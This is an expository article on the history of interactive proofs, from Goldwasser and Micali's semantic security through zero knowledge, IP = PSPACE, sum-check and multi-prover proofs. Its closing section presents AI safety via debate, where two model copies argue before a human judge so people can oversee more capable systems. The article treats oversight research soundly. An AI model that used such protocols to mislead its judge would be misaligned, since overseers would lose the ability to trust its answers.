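# Interactive proofs as the model for AI debate and prover-verifier training

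## From semantic security to interactive proofs, 1982 to 1986

An interactive proof is a protocol in which a powerful party, the prover, tries to convince a much weaker party, the verifier, that a mathematical claim is true. The two exchange messages, with the verifier tossing coins to decide what to ask, and at the end the verifier accepts or rejects the claim. The verifier does not need to trust the prover. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) defined interactive proofs in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, and the idea has since become one of the most important in theoretical computer science. Since 2018, AI safety researchers have used it as a model for how people can check the answers of an AI system more capable than they are. In their version, an AI model is the prover, and a human or a weaker model is the verifier.

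Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali worked on encryption before they worked on interactive proofs. As graduate students at Berkeley in the early 1980s, they were trying to work out how two people could play a fair game of poker over the telephone.

### Encryption that hides every property of a message

Robert Floyd had posed the poker puzzle, and Adi Shamir, Ronald Rivest and Leonard Adleman had proposed a solution. Each player encrypts the cards by raising their numbers to a secret power in modular arithmetic (arithmetic on remainders). In *Zero knowledge probabilistic proof systems*, a historical talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, Goldwasser recalled that Richard Lipton had found a leak in this scheme. A card number that was a square before encryption was still a square afterwards, so an opponent who could not read any card might still tell the high cards from the low ones.

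Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*, traced the leak to a general fault in the public-key encryption of the day. That encryption relied on trapdoor functions, which anyone can compute but only the holder of a secret can invert. A function that is hard to invert on random numbers may be easy to invert on English sentences, and even when the whole message can't be recovered, some facts about it may be. They compared this protection to a handkerchief over the face, which doesn't stop close friends from recognising the wearer or strangers from noting height and hair colour.

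So Goldwasser and Micali asked for more. Suppose an easily computed yes-or-no property holds for a fraction p of all messages, with p at least one half. An eavesdropper who has seen nothing can always guess "yes" and be right with probability p. Under their definition, a scheme is secure only if, for every such property, nobody with realistic computing power can use the ciphertext (the encrypted message) to guess correctly with probability above p + ε, for any ε that is not negligibly small. If seven in ten of an embassy's telegrams mention money, an eavesdropper who holds the ciphertext of one must still be wrong about whether it mentions money roughly three times in ten.

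No deterministic scheme can pass this test. If a message always yields the same ciphertext, an eavesdropper who suspects that the message is "sell" can encrypt "sell" with the public key and compare the two ciphertexts. Encryption therefore has to include coin tosses, so that every message has many possible ciphertexts.

Two years later Goldwasser and Micali (1984), in *Probabilistic Encryption*, named the requirement semantic security and stated it in general form. Whatever an efficient party can compute about a message from its ciphertext, it must also be able to compute without the ciphertext. They defined this by comparing two games. In the first, the adversary knows only how likely each message is and must guess f(m), the value of some function of a secret message m. In the second, the adversary sees the encryption key, chooses f, receives a ciphertext of m and then guesses f(m). The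 system is semantically secure if no efficient adversary guesses correctly noticeably more often in the second game than in the first. The function f can be any function, even one that no computer could evaluate. Claude Shannon had asked for the same thing in 1949 against adversaries of unlimited computing power. Goldwasser and Micali asked for it only against adversaries that run in polynomial time, which makes short keys possible. An adversary runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input.

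Nobody can check every function f in turn, so Goldwasser and Micali proved that a system is semantically secure if no efficient search can find two messages whose encryptions an efficient eavesdropper can tell apart. To show that their own scheme meets this condition, they considered an eavesdropper whose reactions to the encryptions of two messages differ by a margin ε, and changed one message into the other a bit at a time. This takes at most l steps for messages of l bits, so at some step the reaction must change by at least ε/l, and an attacker could use that step to guess a single encrypted bit. Breaking the scheme for long messages is therefore about as hard as breaking it for one bit.

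For that one bit they needed a yes-or-no question that is hard to answer even slightly better than by chance. They used a problem about squares that Gauss had listed in 1801 among the main ones of his *Disquisitiones Arithmeticae*. A number that shares no factor with n is a *quadratic residue* modulo n if it leaves the same remainder on division by n as some perfect square, and a *nonresidue* otherwise. When n is 15, the residues are 1 and 4. A quick calculation, the Jacobi symbol, identifies 7, 11, 13 and 14 as nonresidues, but it can't distinguish the other two nonresidues, 2 and 8, from the residues. Someone who knows that 15 = 3 × 5 can, because 2 and 8 both leave remainder 2 on division by 3, and no square does that. When n is hundreds of digits long and its factors are unknown, no efficient method is known for an ordinary computer.

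In the resulting encryption scheme, the receiver publishes n and a nonresidue y of the well-hidden kind, and keeps the prime factors of n secret. The sender picks a random r, then sends r² modulo n to encode a 0 or y·r² modulo n to encode a 1. With n = 15 and y = 2, a 0 becomes either 1 or 4, and a 1 becomes either 2 or 8. The receiver recovers the bit by testing whether the number is a residue.

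The scheme would be insecure if the problem were hard in its worst cases but easy in most. Goldwasser recalled asking the Berkeley number theorist Derrick Lehmer how he would guess whether a random number was a residue, and Lehmer answered that he was not a gambling man. The two students then proved that, for a given n, guessing a little better than chance on random numbers is as hard as solving every case. They multiplied a difficult number by random squares, which disguises it without changing the answer, and gave the guesser many disguised copies. The scheme's security still rests on the unproven assumption that the problem is hard.

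### Certificates, memory and oracles

Complexity theory sorts problems by how much time and memory a computer needs to solve them as the input grows. The class **P** contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. One example is whether two whole numbers share a factor greater than 1, which Euclid's method determines quickly even for numbers with thousands of digits.

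**NP** contains the problems in which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, however hard the certificate is to find. One example is deciding whether a road map has a round trip that visits every town exactly once. Anyone can check a proposed trip by tracing it on the map, but finding one may take an impractically long search. When a map has no such trip, nobody knows of a short certificate that proves it.

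**PSPACE** contains the problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows polynomially, however long it takes. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. A program can try every line of play in turn, reusing the same memory. **NEXP** is like NP, except that the certificate and the time to check it may both be exponentially long. Suppose a short program describes a map of 2ⁿ towns by computing, for any two towns, whether a road joins them. The problem is to decide whether the towns can be coloured with three colours so that no road joins two towns of the same colour. The certificate is the colouring, which for n = 100 would have more than 10³⁰ entries. Vadhan (2007), in *The Complexity of Zero Knowledge*, notes that NEXP is provably larger than NP, while PSPACE is generally believed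 to be larger but has not been proved so.

An **oracle** is a black box that a machine can query but not inspect. Each answer counts as one step, however long it would take to compute. With an oracle for quadratic residues, a machine as weak as a pocket calculator could decrypt Goldwasser and Micali's ciphertexts. Theorists use oracles to study what would follow if a particular problem could be solved in one step. In the AI literature, the oracle usually stands for human judgement, an experiment or a database.

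### Proofs "explained in class"

Poker played by telephone also raised a question about proofs. At the end of a game, the players showed each other that they had followed the rules by revealing the factors of the numbers they had used as keys. Goldwasser described the question as whether a player could prove that she had played fairly without revealing the factors, and whether anyone could prove that a number is a quadratic residue without revealing a square root of it.

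With an ordinary written proof, the answer seemed to be no. An NP certificate is a fixed string, such as a square root or a list of factors, and whoever receives it keeps it. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore widened the notion of proof. They wrote that NP deals with proofs that can be "written down in a book", and they wanted to capture those that can be "explained in class". Explaining a proof in class is easier because students can ask questions at the crucial points, whereas an author has to answer every possible question in advance.

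In their formal model the prover has unlimited computing power. The verifier runs in polynomial time and can toss coins. The two share the claim as a common input and take turns sending messages, until the verifier accepts or rejects. The pair forms an interactive proof system for a problem if two conditions hold:

- **Completeness.** If the claim is true and the prover follows the protocol, the verifier accepts with high probability.
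- **Soundness.** If the claim is false, the verifier accepts with only a small probability, whatever strategy the prover adopts.

The 1985 paper requires the probability of error to fall below 1/nᵏ for every fixed k as the input length n grows. Vadhan requires only that the verifier accept a true claim with probability at least 2/3 and a false one with probability at most 1/3. The choice makes no difference, because the verifier can repeat the protocol many times and go by the majority, which shrinks the error exponentially.

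Completeness applies to one particular honest prover, while soundness applies to every possible prover, including ones whose program nobody has seen. The verifier therefore needs no information about the prover and has to trust only the randomness of its own coins. The definition requires proofs only of true claims, since for a false claim it is enough that the verifier will probably not accept it. The honest prover must be able to do something that the verifier cannot, because otherwise the verifier could play both parts and solve the problem alone.

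Gilles Brassard, David Chaum and Claude Crépeau later weakened soundness so that it holds only against cheating provers limited to polynomial time. Cryptographers call a protocol with this weaker guarantee an *argument* to distinguish it from a proof.

### Telling two shuffled graphs apart

In 1986, Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson devised the best-known interactive proof, which shows that two graphs are not isomorphic. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. One can prove that two graphs are isomorphic by writing down the relabelling. Proving that they are *not* isomorphic is harder, because one would have to rule out every relabelling, and graphs of 60 points have about 8 × 10⁸¹. No short certificate of non-isomorphism is known that works for all pairs of graphs.

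Suppose the prover claims that graphs G₀ and G₁ are not isomorphic. One round goes as follows:

1. The verifier tosses a coin in secret and picks G₀ or G₁ accordingly.
2. It shuffles the labels of the chosen graph at random and sends the result, H, to the prover.
3. The prover announces which of the two graphs H came from.
4. The verifier compares this answer with its coin and rejects the claim if they differ.

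If the claim is true, H is isomorphic to exactly one of the two graphs. A prover with unlimited power can always tell which, so the protocol is complete. If the claim is false, random shuffles of G₀ and G₁ have the same probability distribution, so H gives no information about the coin. Even an unlimited prover can then only guess, and is right with probability 1/2. The chance that a cheating prover passes 20 rounds, each with a fresh coin, is 1/2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

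Two graphs on four points illustrate the protocol. Let G₀ be a star, with one centre joined to three outer points, and G₁ a path that runs through the four points in a line. Both have three edges, but only the star has a point with three neighbours. Shuffling the labels doesn't change this, so the prover can always tell which graph the verifier picked. In this small case the verifier could see the difference itself. The protocol is useful for large graphs with no such feature, where it can convince the verifier that the graphs are not isomorphic even though the verifier has no means of working that out.

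The 1985 paper contains an earlier protocol with the same structure, which clearly draws on encryption. The prover claims that y is a quadratic nonresidue modulo n. The verifier picks a random r, tosses a coin to decide whether to send r² or y·r², and asks the prover which it sent. With n = 15 and y = 2, the possible messages are 1 or 4 in the first case and 2 or 8 in the second, so the prover can tell them apart. If the prover had falsely claimed that 4 was a nonresidue, both cases would have produced 1 or 4, and the prover would have had to guess. The messages are ciphertexts of the 1982 scheme. The verifier encrypts its coin toss with y as part of the key, and the prover shows that y is a nonresidue by decrypting it. If y were a residue, decryption would be impossible because the encryptions of 0 and 1 would coincide.

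### The simulator

Goldwasser and colleagues also wanted to measure what the verifier learns beyond the truth of the claim being proved, so they needed a definition of knowledge for parties with limited computing power. By their definition, a message conveys knowledge if it contains the result of a computation that the receiver could not have carried out. A message of a hundred random bits gives the receiver a hundred bits of information but no knowledge, because the receiver could have tossed the coins itself.

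They illustrated the idea with a crime reporter who is thinking of calling a police officer. If the reporter can make up conversations about the case that are just like the ones he would really have with the officer, he has no need to call. In a *zero-knowledge* proof, the verifier is in the reporter's position. There must be an efficient program, called the simulator, that is given only that the claim is true and generates conversations that no efficient test can distinguish from real ones. The verifier could then run the simulator itself and compute anything it could have computed from a real conversation.

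The protocol for proving that y *is* a quadratic residue shows how a simulator works. It is the first full example in the journal version of *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989). The prover knows a number s with s² = y modulo n and wants to keep it secret. In each round the prover picks a random r and sends u = r², and the verifier replies with a random bit. If the bit is 0, the prover reveals r, a square root of u; if it is 1, the prover reveals r·s, a square root of u·y. When y is not a residue, u and u·y cannot both have square roots, so a cheating prover can answer at most one of the two bits, and the verifier catches it with probability at least 1/2 in every round.

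The simulator does not have s, so it works backwards. It guesses which bit the verifier will send, picks the answer w at random, and then computes u as w² if it guessed 0 or w²/y if it guessed 1. It gives u to the verifier's program. If the reply matches the guess, the simulator supplies w to complete the round. If not, it resets the program to its state before the round and tries again. Since y is a residue, u is a uniformly random residue under either guess, so the reply is independent of the guess and matches it half the time. Each round therefore takes two attempts on average, and the resulting conversations have exactly the same distribution as real ones.

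A program without the secret can produce a perfect conversation, but a cheating prover cannot, because a live prover must commit to u before it sees the question and cannot rewind the verifier. The verifier tossed the coins itself, so it has good reason to be convinced. The record of the conversation is no evidence to anyone else, since it could be forged. By contrast, as Vadhan points out, anyone who receives an NP certificate can copy it and use it to convince others.

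Set next to each other, the definitions of 1982 and 1985 have the same form.

| | Semantic security | Zero knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| The weaker party | An eavesdropper limited to polynomial time | A verifier limited to polynomial time |
| What it receives | A ciphertext | The prover's messages |
| What it has in any case | The encryption key, and the probability of each message | The claim, and the fact that the claim is true |
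| The requirement | What it can compute about the message with the ciphertext, it can compute without it | What it can compute after the conversation, it could have computed before |
| How to establish it | Show that it cannot find two messages whose encryptions it can tell apart | Build a simulator whose conversations it cannot tell from real ones |

Both sides of the bottom row use computational indistinguishability. Two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if no polynomial-time test gives noticeably different results on samples from them. Goldwasser and colleagues took this notion from the encryption paper, and their example is the encryptions of 0 and the encryptions of 1.

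Unlike the eavesdropper in the encryption paper, who only listens, a verifier takes part and may break the rules. The simple nonresidue protocol leaks information to such a verifier. If it wants to know whether 42 is a residue, it can send 42 in place of a number it made properly, and the prover's answer will tell it. An honest verifier learns nothing, because it only hears its own coin tosses repeated, but the definition requires a simulator for *every* efficient verifier. The 1985 paper fixes this by making the verifier show that it already knows the answer. The verifier sends extra numbers made in the same two ways, then shows how it made a random half of them and how the rest relate to its question. A simulator can run the verifier's program twice with the same coins, asking it to show how it made a different half each time. For some extra number, one run shows how the verifier made it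 and the other shows how it relates to the question. Together, these reveal the answer that the simulator must give.

In the journal version, the authors reported that their definition had let them prove every intuitively obvious fact they had tried, such as that repeating a zero-knowledge protocol keeps it zero-knowledge. They first had to amend the definition to let the verifier start with extra information from earlier conversations, and they said only time would tell whether it needed further changes. Their two protocols are zero-knowledge without any unproven assumption. The hardness of the residue problem matters only because a verifier that could solve the problem would not need a prover. In 1986 Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson extended zero knowledge to every problem in NP, provided that secure encryption exists.

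Haber (1987), in *The Theory of Minimum-Knowledge Protocols*, restated the definition using an oracle. The simulator may query the oracle once, and the oracle returns the result that the protocol is meant to deliver. If the simulator can reproduce the whole conversation from that answer, the protocol has conveyed only the result. This version also covers protocols that compute something other than a verdict.

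### Secret coins and public coins

Goldwasser recounted in her talk that conference committees rejected the interactive proofs paper four times between 1983 and 1985, each time under a different title. Some readers objected that a proof is something one writes down in a book. The first title was "Proofs with untrusted oracles", which describes the prover well, followed by "Interactive and minimal computations" and "The information content of proof systems". Rackoff joined for the fourth submission. The fifth was accepted, though Goldwasser said that today she would never submit a paper five times.

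By the time Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff's paper appeared in 1985, László Babai had independently published a similar idea called Arthur–Merlin games. Merlin is the all-powerful prover and King Arthur is the verifier. Unlike the prover in Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff's model, Merlin sees every coin the verifier tosses, and Arthur's messages consist only of those tosses. Complexity theorists call Arthur's coins *public coins* and those in the other model *private coins*.

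In 1986, Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved that every problem that has an interactive proof with private coins also has one with public coins. A year earlier, Goldwasser and colleagues had written that they believed Babai's public-coin games to be strictly weaker than their own. Some individual protocols do depend on secrecy. The graph protocol fails if the prover can see which graph the verifier picked, and the protocol for nonresidues fails if the verifier's choice is revealed.

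Their idea, as Goldwasser explained it, is to turn the claim into a statement about the size of a set. In the earlier example, the claim that 2 is a nonresidue modulo 15, the set contains all numbers of the form r² or 2·r², which are 1, 2, 4 and 8. If 2 were a residue, both forms would give the same numbers and the set would have only two members. Merlin therefore has to convince Arthur that the set is large, and Arthur can test this without keeping any secrets. Arthur announces a random rule that sorts numbers into bins and names one bin at random. Merlin must produce a member of the set that falls into that bin, along with the r that shows it belongs. Merlin succeeds markedly more often when the set is twice as large, so enough repetitions show Arthur which case holds.

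Keeping the coins secret hardly affects which claims a verifier can check. Goldwasser and colleagues still saw good reason to keep both models, since private coins make protocols easier to design and public coins make theorems easier to prove. Converting a private-coin protocol to public coins can destroy zero knowledge, because Arthur learns things from an argument about the size of a set that the original protocol kept from him. They conjectured in 1989 that some problems have perfect or statistical zero-knowledge proofs only with private coins. In her talk, Goldwasser credited Salil Vadhan with a conversion, published in 2005, that preserves zero knowledge, though possibly in a weaker form.

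In 1986 it was still unclear how much a verifier gains from being able to ask questions. Apart from graph non-isomorphism, the known examples of problems that had an interactive proof but were not known to be in NP were a few questions about groups of matrices, which Babai and Endre Szemerédi had found. Paul Feldman had shown that a prover gains nothing from more than a polynomial amount of memory, so every problem with an interactive proof is in PSPACE. It was not known until 1989 that interactive proofs reach all of PSPACE.

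## How a weak verifier can check an all-powerful prover

In December 1989, computer scientists proved that a powerful prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. This result is known as IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs. *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992) introduced the method behind the proof, and *IP = PSPACE* (Shamir, 1992) extended it to all of PSPACE.

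### Why the theorem came as a surprise

In the late 1980s most theorists thought that IP was not much larger than NP, and they doubted that it contained **coNP**, the class of problems in which every "no" answer has a short certificate. One such problem is whether a logical formula is false for every way of setting its variables to true or false. A single setting that makes the formula true proves that the answer is "no". Proving a "yes" seems to require checking every setting, and a formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ of them.

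Two results supported the doubt. In 1987, Ravi Boppana, Johan Håstad and Stathis Zachos showed that protocols with a fixed number of rounds cannot handle all of coNP unless many complexity classes that theorists believe to be different are the same. In *Are there interactive protocols for co-NP languages?* (1988), Sipser and Fortnow constructed an oracle for which some coNP problem has no interactive proof, even though the prover and the verifier can both query the oracle. They then conjectured, as Fortnow recalled in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory*, that some coNP problems have no interactive proofs even without oracles.

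Babai's 1990 essay *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* described such oracle results as an "emotional barrier" that took courage to ignore. On 27 November 1989 Noam Nisan e-mailed a few friends that he had an interactive proof, with several provers, for the value of the permanent. The permanent of a matrix is defined like the determinant but without the minus signs, and computing it is at least as hard as any problem in coNP. The known oracle result applied to proofs with several provers as well as to proofs with one, so a method that avoided it for several provers might also avoid it for one. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow and Howard Karloff, working with Nisan, had a protocol with one prover by 11 December and announced it by e-mail two days later.

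Babai guessed that at least a dozen people then began racing to extend the protocol to PSPACE. Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of the telephone poker scheme, succeeded first. His e-mail from Israel, with the subject line "IP=PSPACE", reached Chicago on 26 December.

### The sum-check protocol

Babai and Fortnow, and separately Shamir, soon replaced the permanent with the simpler problem of counting the variable settings that make a logical formula true. Theorists call the resulting protocol **sum-check**.

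The prover and verifier first turn the formula into a polynomial, writing 1 for true and 0 for false. "x and y" becomes xy, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. "x or y" is the same as "not (not x and not y)", so it becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). When every variable is 0 or 1, the polynomial equals 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false, so adding up its values over all such settings counts the settings that make the formula true.

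The polynomial also has values at numbers other than 0 and 1, where the formula has no meaning, and the protocol depends on these. To keep the numbers small, both parties calculate modulo a prime that is larger than any possible count. Take the formula "x or y", the polynomial f(x, y) = x + y − xy and the prime 101. Three of the four settings make the formula true, and an honest prover can show this as follows:

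1. The prover claims that f(0,0) + f(0,1) + f(1,0) + f(1,1) = 3.
2. The prover adds up over y only and leaves x as an unknown X. Since f(X,0) + f(X,1) = X + 1, it sends the polynomial X + 1.
3. The verifier substitutes 0 and 1 for X and gets 1 + 2 = 3, which agrees with the claim. It then picks a random number between 0 and 100, say 5, and sends it to the prover. Because 5 + 1 = 6, the prover now has to defend the claim that f(5,0) + f(5,1) = 6.
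4. The prover leaves y as an unknown Y and sends f(5,Y), which is 5 − 4Y.
5. The verifier substitutes 0 and 1 for Y and gets 5 + 1 = 6, as it should. It picks another random number, say 7. Because 5 − 28 = −23, which is 78 modulo 101, the claim is now that f(5,7) = 78.
6. The verifier calculates f(5,7) = 5 + 7 − 35 = −23 from the formula. This is also 78, so it accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims the count is 4. It can't send X + 1, because the values at 0 and 1 add up to 3 and the verifier would reject. It has to send a different polynomial, such as 2X + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 3. When the verifier picks 5, the prover has to defend the claim that f(5,0) + f(5,1) = 11, although the true sum is 6. It must lie again, perhaps by sending 5 + Y, whose values at 0 and 1 are 5 and 6. The verifier picks 7 and gets 12 from this polynomial, but it calculates f(5,7) itself and gets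 78, so it rejects.

The cheating prover escapes detection only if a random number turns its false claim into a true one. In the first round this happens with probability 1/101, because the polynomials 2X + 1 and X + 1 agree only at 0. No other polynomial would give the prover a better chance, because the verifier allows only polynomials of degree 1, and two different ones agree at no more than one point. The same limit applies in the second round, so the prover's total chance of escaping detection is at most 2/101, or just under 2 per cent.

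With n variables the protocol takes n rounds, and each round replaces one variable with a random number. Babai, Fortnow and Lund, in *Non-deterministic exponential time has two-prover interactive protocols*, show that in general the probability of error is at most the number of variables times the highest degree in any one variable, divided by the number of values from which the verifier picks. Suppose a formula has 100 variables and none of them occurs more than 300 times, so the degree in each is at most 300. With a prime above 2¹⁰⁰, a cheating prover goes undetected with probability below 1 in 10²⁵. The verifier receives 100 polynomials with at most 301 coefficients each and evaluates the formula's polynomial once, whereas counting directly would take about 10³⁰ evaluations.

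The verifier sends only random numbers, so sum-check is a public-coin protocol. The order of the messages still matters, because if the prover knew that the first random number would be 5, it could send a false polynomial with the right value at 5 and answer honestly from then on.

### Why a random point exposes a lie

Two formulas can differ at a single setting of their variables. For example, "x₁ and x₂ and … and x₁₀₀" is true only when all 100 variables are true, so it differs from an always-false formula at just one of 2¹⁰⁰ settings. A verifier that tried random settings of 0s and 1s would almost certainly miss the difference.

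The polynomials for these two formulas are the product x₁x₂⋯x₁₀₀ and the constant 0. If the verifier picks each xᵢ at random modulo a prime just above a million, the product is 0 only when at least one xᵢ is 0, which happens about once in 10,000 tries. The two polynomials therefore differ almost everywhere, although the formulas differ on only one assignment of truth values.

Modulo a prime, a nonzero polynomial of degree d in one variable has at most d roots, so two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points. The **Schwartz–Zippel lemma** extends this to several variables. It states that a nonzero polynomial of total degree d evaluates to zero with probability at most d/N when each variable is picked at random from a set of N values. Sum-check handles one variable at a time, so its error bound needs only the one-variable fact.

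### From counting to all of PSPACE

Counting already handles coNP, because a formula's count is 0 exactly when no values of its variables make it true. To reach PSPACE, Shamir had to handle formulas that contain "for every" and "there is". The Hex problem has this form, because the first player can force a win if there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move, and so on until the board is full and the first player has won. Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer had shown how to turn any problem in PSPACE into the question of whether such a *quantified formula* is true.

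To turn a quantified formula into arithmetic, one replaces "there is a y" with a sum over y = 0 and y = 1, and "for every x" with a product over x = 0 and x = 1. The formula is true exactly when the result is not zero. For example, "for every x there is a y such that x or y" becomes

(f(0,0) + f(0,1)) × (f(1,0) + f(1,1)) = 1 × 2 = 2,

so it is true. "For every x and every y, x or y" becomes 0 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 0, so it is false. The prover and verifier can then run sum-check as before, except that in a "for every" round the verifier multiplies the values at 0 and 1 instead of adding them. The final number may have exponentially many digits, so the prover begins by naming a prime of manageable size modulo which it is not zero.

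Each "for every" multiplies two polynomials together, which can double the degree. After 30 of them, the prover might have to send a polynomial with more than a billion coefficients. This problem had stopped the group in Chicago. Shamir solved it by rewriting the formula and renaming variables so that no variable passes through more than two "for every" steps.

Alexander Shen later found a simpler way to keep the degree down, and *Lecture Notes 22*, from a complexity course at Boston University, uses a version of it. Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, one can replace any polynomial F(X) with X·F(1) + (1 − X)·F(0), which has the same values at 0 and 1 but degree at most 1. For instance, X² + 1 becomes X + 1. The verifier checks each replacement in an extra round. The prover sends F, the verifier checks whether F(0) and F(1) give the claimed value when combined by this rule, and the protocol continues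 with F at a new random point.

The other half of the theorem, Feldman's result that every problem in IP is also in PSPACE, is easier to prove. The possible conversations form a tree in which the prover and the verifier take turns. At each of the prover's turns, a computer takes the highest chance of acceptance among the possible messages, and at each of the verifier's turns it takes the average over the coin tosses. The number at the root is the best chance any prover has of getting the verifier to accept. This calculation may take exponentially long, but the computer can explore one branch at a time and reuse its memory, like the program that tries every line of play in Hex.

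Sum-check works only because the verifier has the claim as an explicit formula. At the end of the protocol, the verifier must compute f(5,7) itself, even though (5,7) is not a true/false setting of the variables. It can because "and", "or" and "not" have become multiplication and subtraction, which work on 5 and 7 as well as on 0 and 1.

The honest prover also has to do a great deal of computation. For a formula with 100 variables, the obvious way to compute the first message is to add up about 10³⁰ values. Even to prove only that no setting of the variables makes the formula true, the prover has to solve counting problems, which theorists believe are much harder than deciding whether such a setting exists. Lund and colleagues left open whether a prover that could only decide whether such settings exist would be powerful enough. Later protocols let the honest prover run in polynomial time,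 but for a narrower range of claims.

### Two provers in separate rooms

Michael Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Joe Kilian and Wigderson proposed in 1988 that a verifier could question several provers who cannot communicate. Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser, in *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*, compare the provers to two suspects in a bank robbery. If the suspects are innocent, they can convince the police more easily when each confirms the other's story from a separate room. In January 1990 Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that MIP, the class of problems that have proofs of this kind, equals NEXP. For example, two provers can convince the verifier that three colours are enough for a map of 2ⁿ towns, even though the colouring is too long for the verifier to read.

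The verifier asks one prover its questions, then repeats a randomly chosen one to the other prover and rejects if the answers differ. The second prover doesn't know what else the verifier has asked, so its answer can depend only on that question, as if it were reading from a fixed table. The first prover has to keep to the same table or risk a contradiction, whereas a single prover could change its answers to suit the latest question. To use sum-check, the verifier also needs the table to contain the values of a low-degree polynomial, which it tests by checking that the entries along randomly chosen lines rise or fall evenly. The provers may talk between repetitions of the procedure, but not during one. If they could share questions as they arrived, they would in effect be a single prover, and a proof system with a single prover can't handle problems outside PSPACE.

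### When part of the claim is a black box

Now suppose the claim is about an oracle instead of a formula. The oracle takes two bits x and y and returns one bit O(x, y), and the prover claims that it returns 1 in three of the four cases. Even if the oracle computes "x or y", the verifier can't finish the protocol, because it can query the oracle only on 0s and 1s, not at (5, 7).

The verifier could try to reconstruct the polynomial from the oracle's answers. The simplest polynomial that agrees with the oracle on 0s and 1s has, at the point (5, 7), the value

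24·O(0,0) − 28·O(0,1) − 30·O(1,0) + 35·O(1,1).

For "x or y", this is −28 − 30 + 35 = −23, or 78 modulo 101, as before. But the verifier had to query all four cases to get it. With 100 bits it would need 2¹⁰⁰ queries, and it could count the answers itself with the same effort.

Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992), in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False*, proved that no other protocol avoids the problem. They considered a random oracle, which answers "yes" or "no" to each string of bits as if a coin toss had fixed the answer in advance, and the claim that it answers "yes" to an odd number of the strings of length n. A machine with little memory can check this claim by querying the strings one at a time and tracking whether the number of "yes" answers so far is odd or even, so the question is in PSPACE for machines with access to the oracle.

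A polynomial-time verifier can query only a tiny fraction of the strings. If n is 100 and the verifier makes a million queries, the average chance that it queries a particular string is less than 1 in 10²⁴. Chang and colleagues pick a string that the verifier queries with probability below 1/3 and change the oracle's answer to it. This turns an odd count into an even one, so a true claim becomes false. If the prover answers as it did before the change, the verifier's decision can differ only when it queries that string. A verifier that accepted the true claim with probability above 2/3, as completeness requires, therefore accepts the false one with probability above 1/3, which violates soundness. It follows that each verifier fails on at least a third of all oracles at each sufficiently large length n. The probability that it is right at every length is zero, and so is the probability that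 some verifier succeeds.

A result **relativises** if it still holds when every party has access to the same oracle, whatever the oracle is. The result that IP lies within PSPACE relativises, because a computer can still work through the tree of conversations when the verifier queries the oracle. The converse, that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof, does not relativise. It fails with probability 1 for a random oracle, although it holds for some oracles, such as one that solves PSPACE problems.

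MIP = NEXP fails to relativise too. Fortnow and colleagues showed this with the claim that an oracle answers "yes" to every string of length n. A single exception among the 2ⁿ strings makes the claim false, and the verifier has almost no chance of finding it. Comparing the answers of two provers doesn't help, because they can both consistently insist that there is no exception.

Before 1989, theorists saw opposite answers under different oracles as a sign that a problem was out of reach. Chang and colleagues quote John Hopcroft, who wrote in 1984 that nobody had yet solved such a problem. IP = PSPACE and MIP = NEXP were the first natural exceptions.

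Chang and colleagues also describe a protocol for PSPACE that works with any oracle and shows how much the polynomials contribute. The prover claims that a computation of 2^q steps ends in a certain state, and gives the verifier the state halfway through. The verifier tosses a coin to choose one of the halves and asks for the state in the middle of that half. It keeps halving until one step is left, which it checks itself, querying the oracle if necessary. If the claim about a stretch of the computation is false, the claim about at least one of its halves is false too, so a false original claim leads the verifier to a false step with probability at least 1/2^q. For q = 100, this guarantees only about a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of catching the lie, which is too small to be useful. Sum-check raises the chance to nearly 1 because a false polynomial differs from the correct one at almost every point,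 but it requires the verifier to evaluate the claim at values other than 0 and 1.

Fortnow found that IP = PSPACE holds for algebraically extended oracles, which answer queries at points such as (5, 7) as well as at 0s and 1s. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) note that both theorems still hold if the parties also have access to a low-degree polynomial that agrees with the oracle on 0s and 1s. An external database, or a human judge modeled as an oracle, does not provide access to such a polynomial.

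## The case for two competing provers: AI safety via debate

When a verifier can only query an oracle, a second prover who argues for the opposite answer can make up for the missing polynomial. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems this way. Two copies of a model argue before a human judge, and training rewards the one the judge declares the winner. All three authors were then at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving later developed the idea as chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Since 2026 he has continued at Resolution, a nonprofit he co-founded to work on aligning superintelligent AI.

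People can train a model by showing it how to do a task or, if they can't do the task themselves, by judging its attempts. Someone who could never program a robot to do a backflip can still recognise one. Neither method works when an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to notice. A model could learn to point out such flaws, but its objections may also contain errors that a person can't see. Irving and colleagues therefore proposed a debate, in which one model objects and the other replies until a person has heard enough to decide.

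### The rules of the game

The simplest version of the game has five rules:

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the debate and picks a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one debater wins exactly when the other loses.

The judge might be told to choose the debater "who said the most useful true thing". The debates are used only to train the model, so someone who asks the trained model a question gets its opening answer without a debate.

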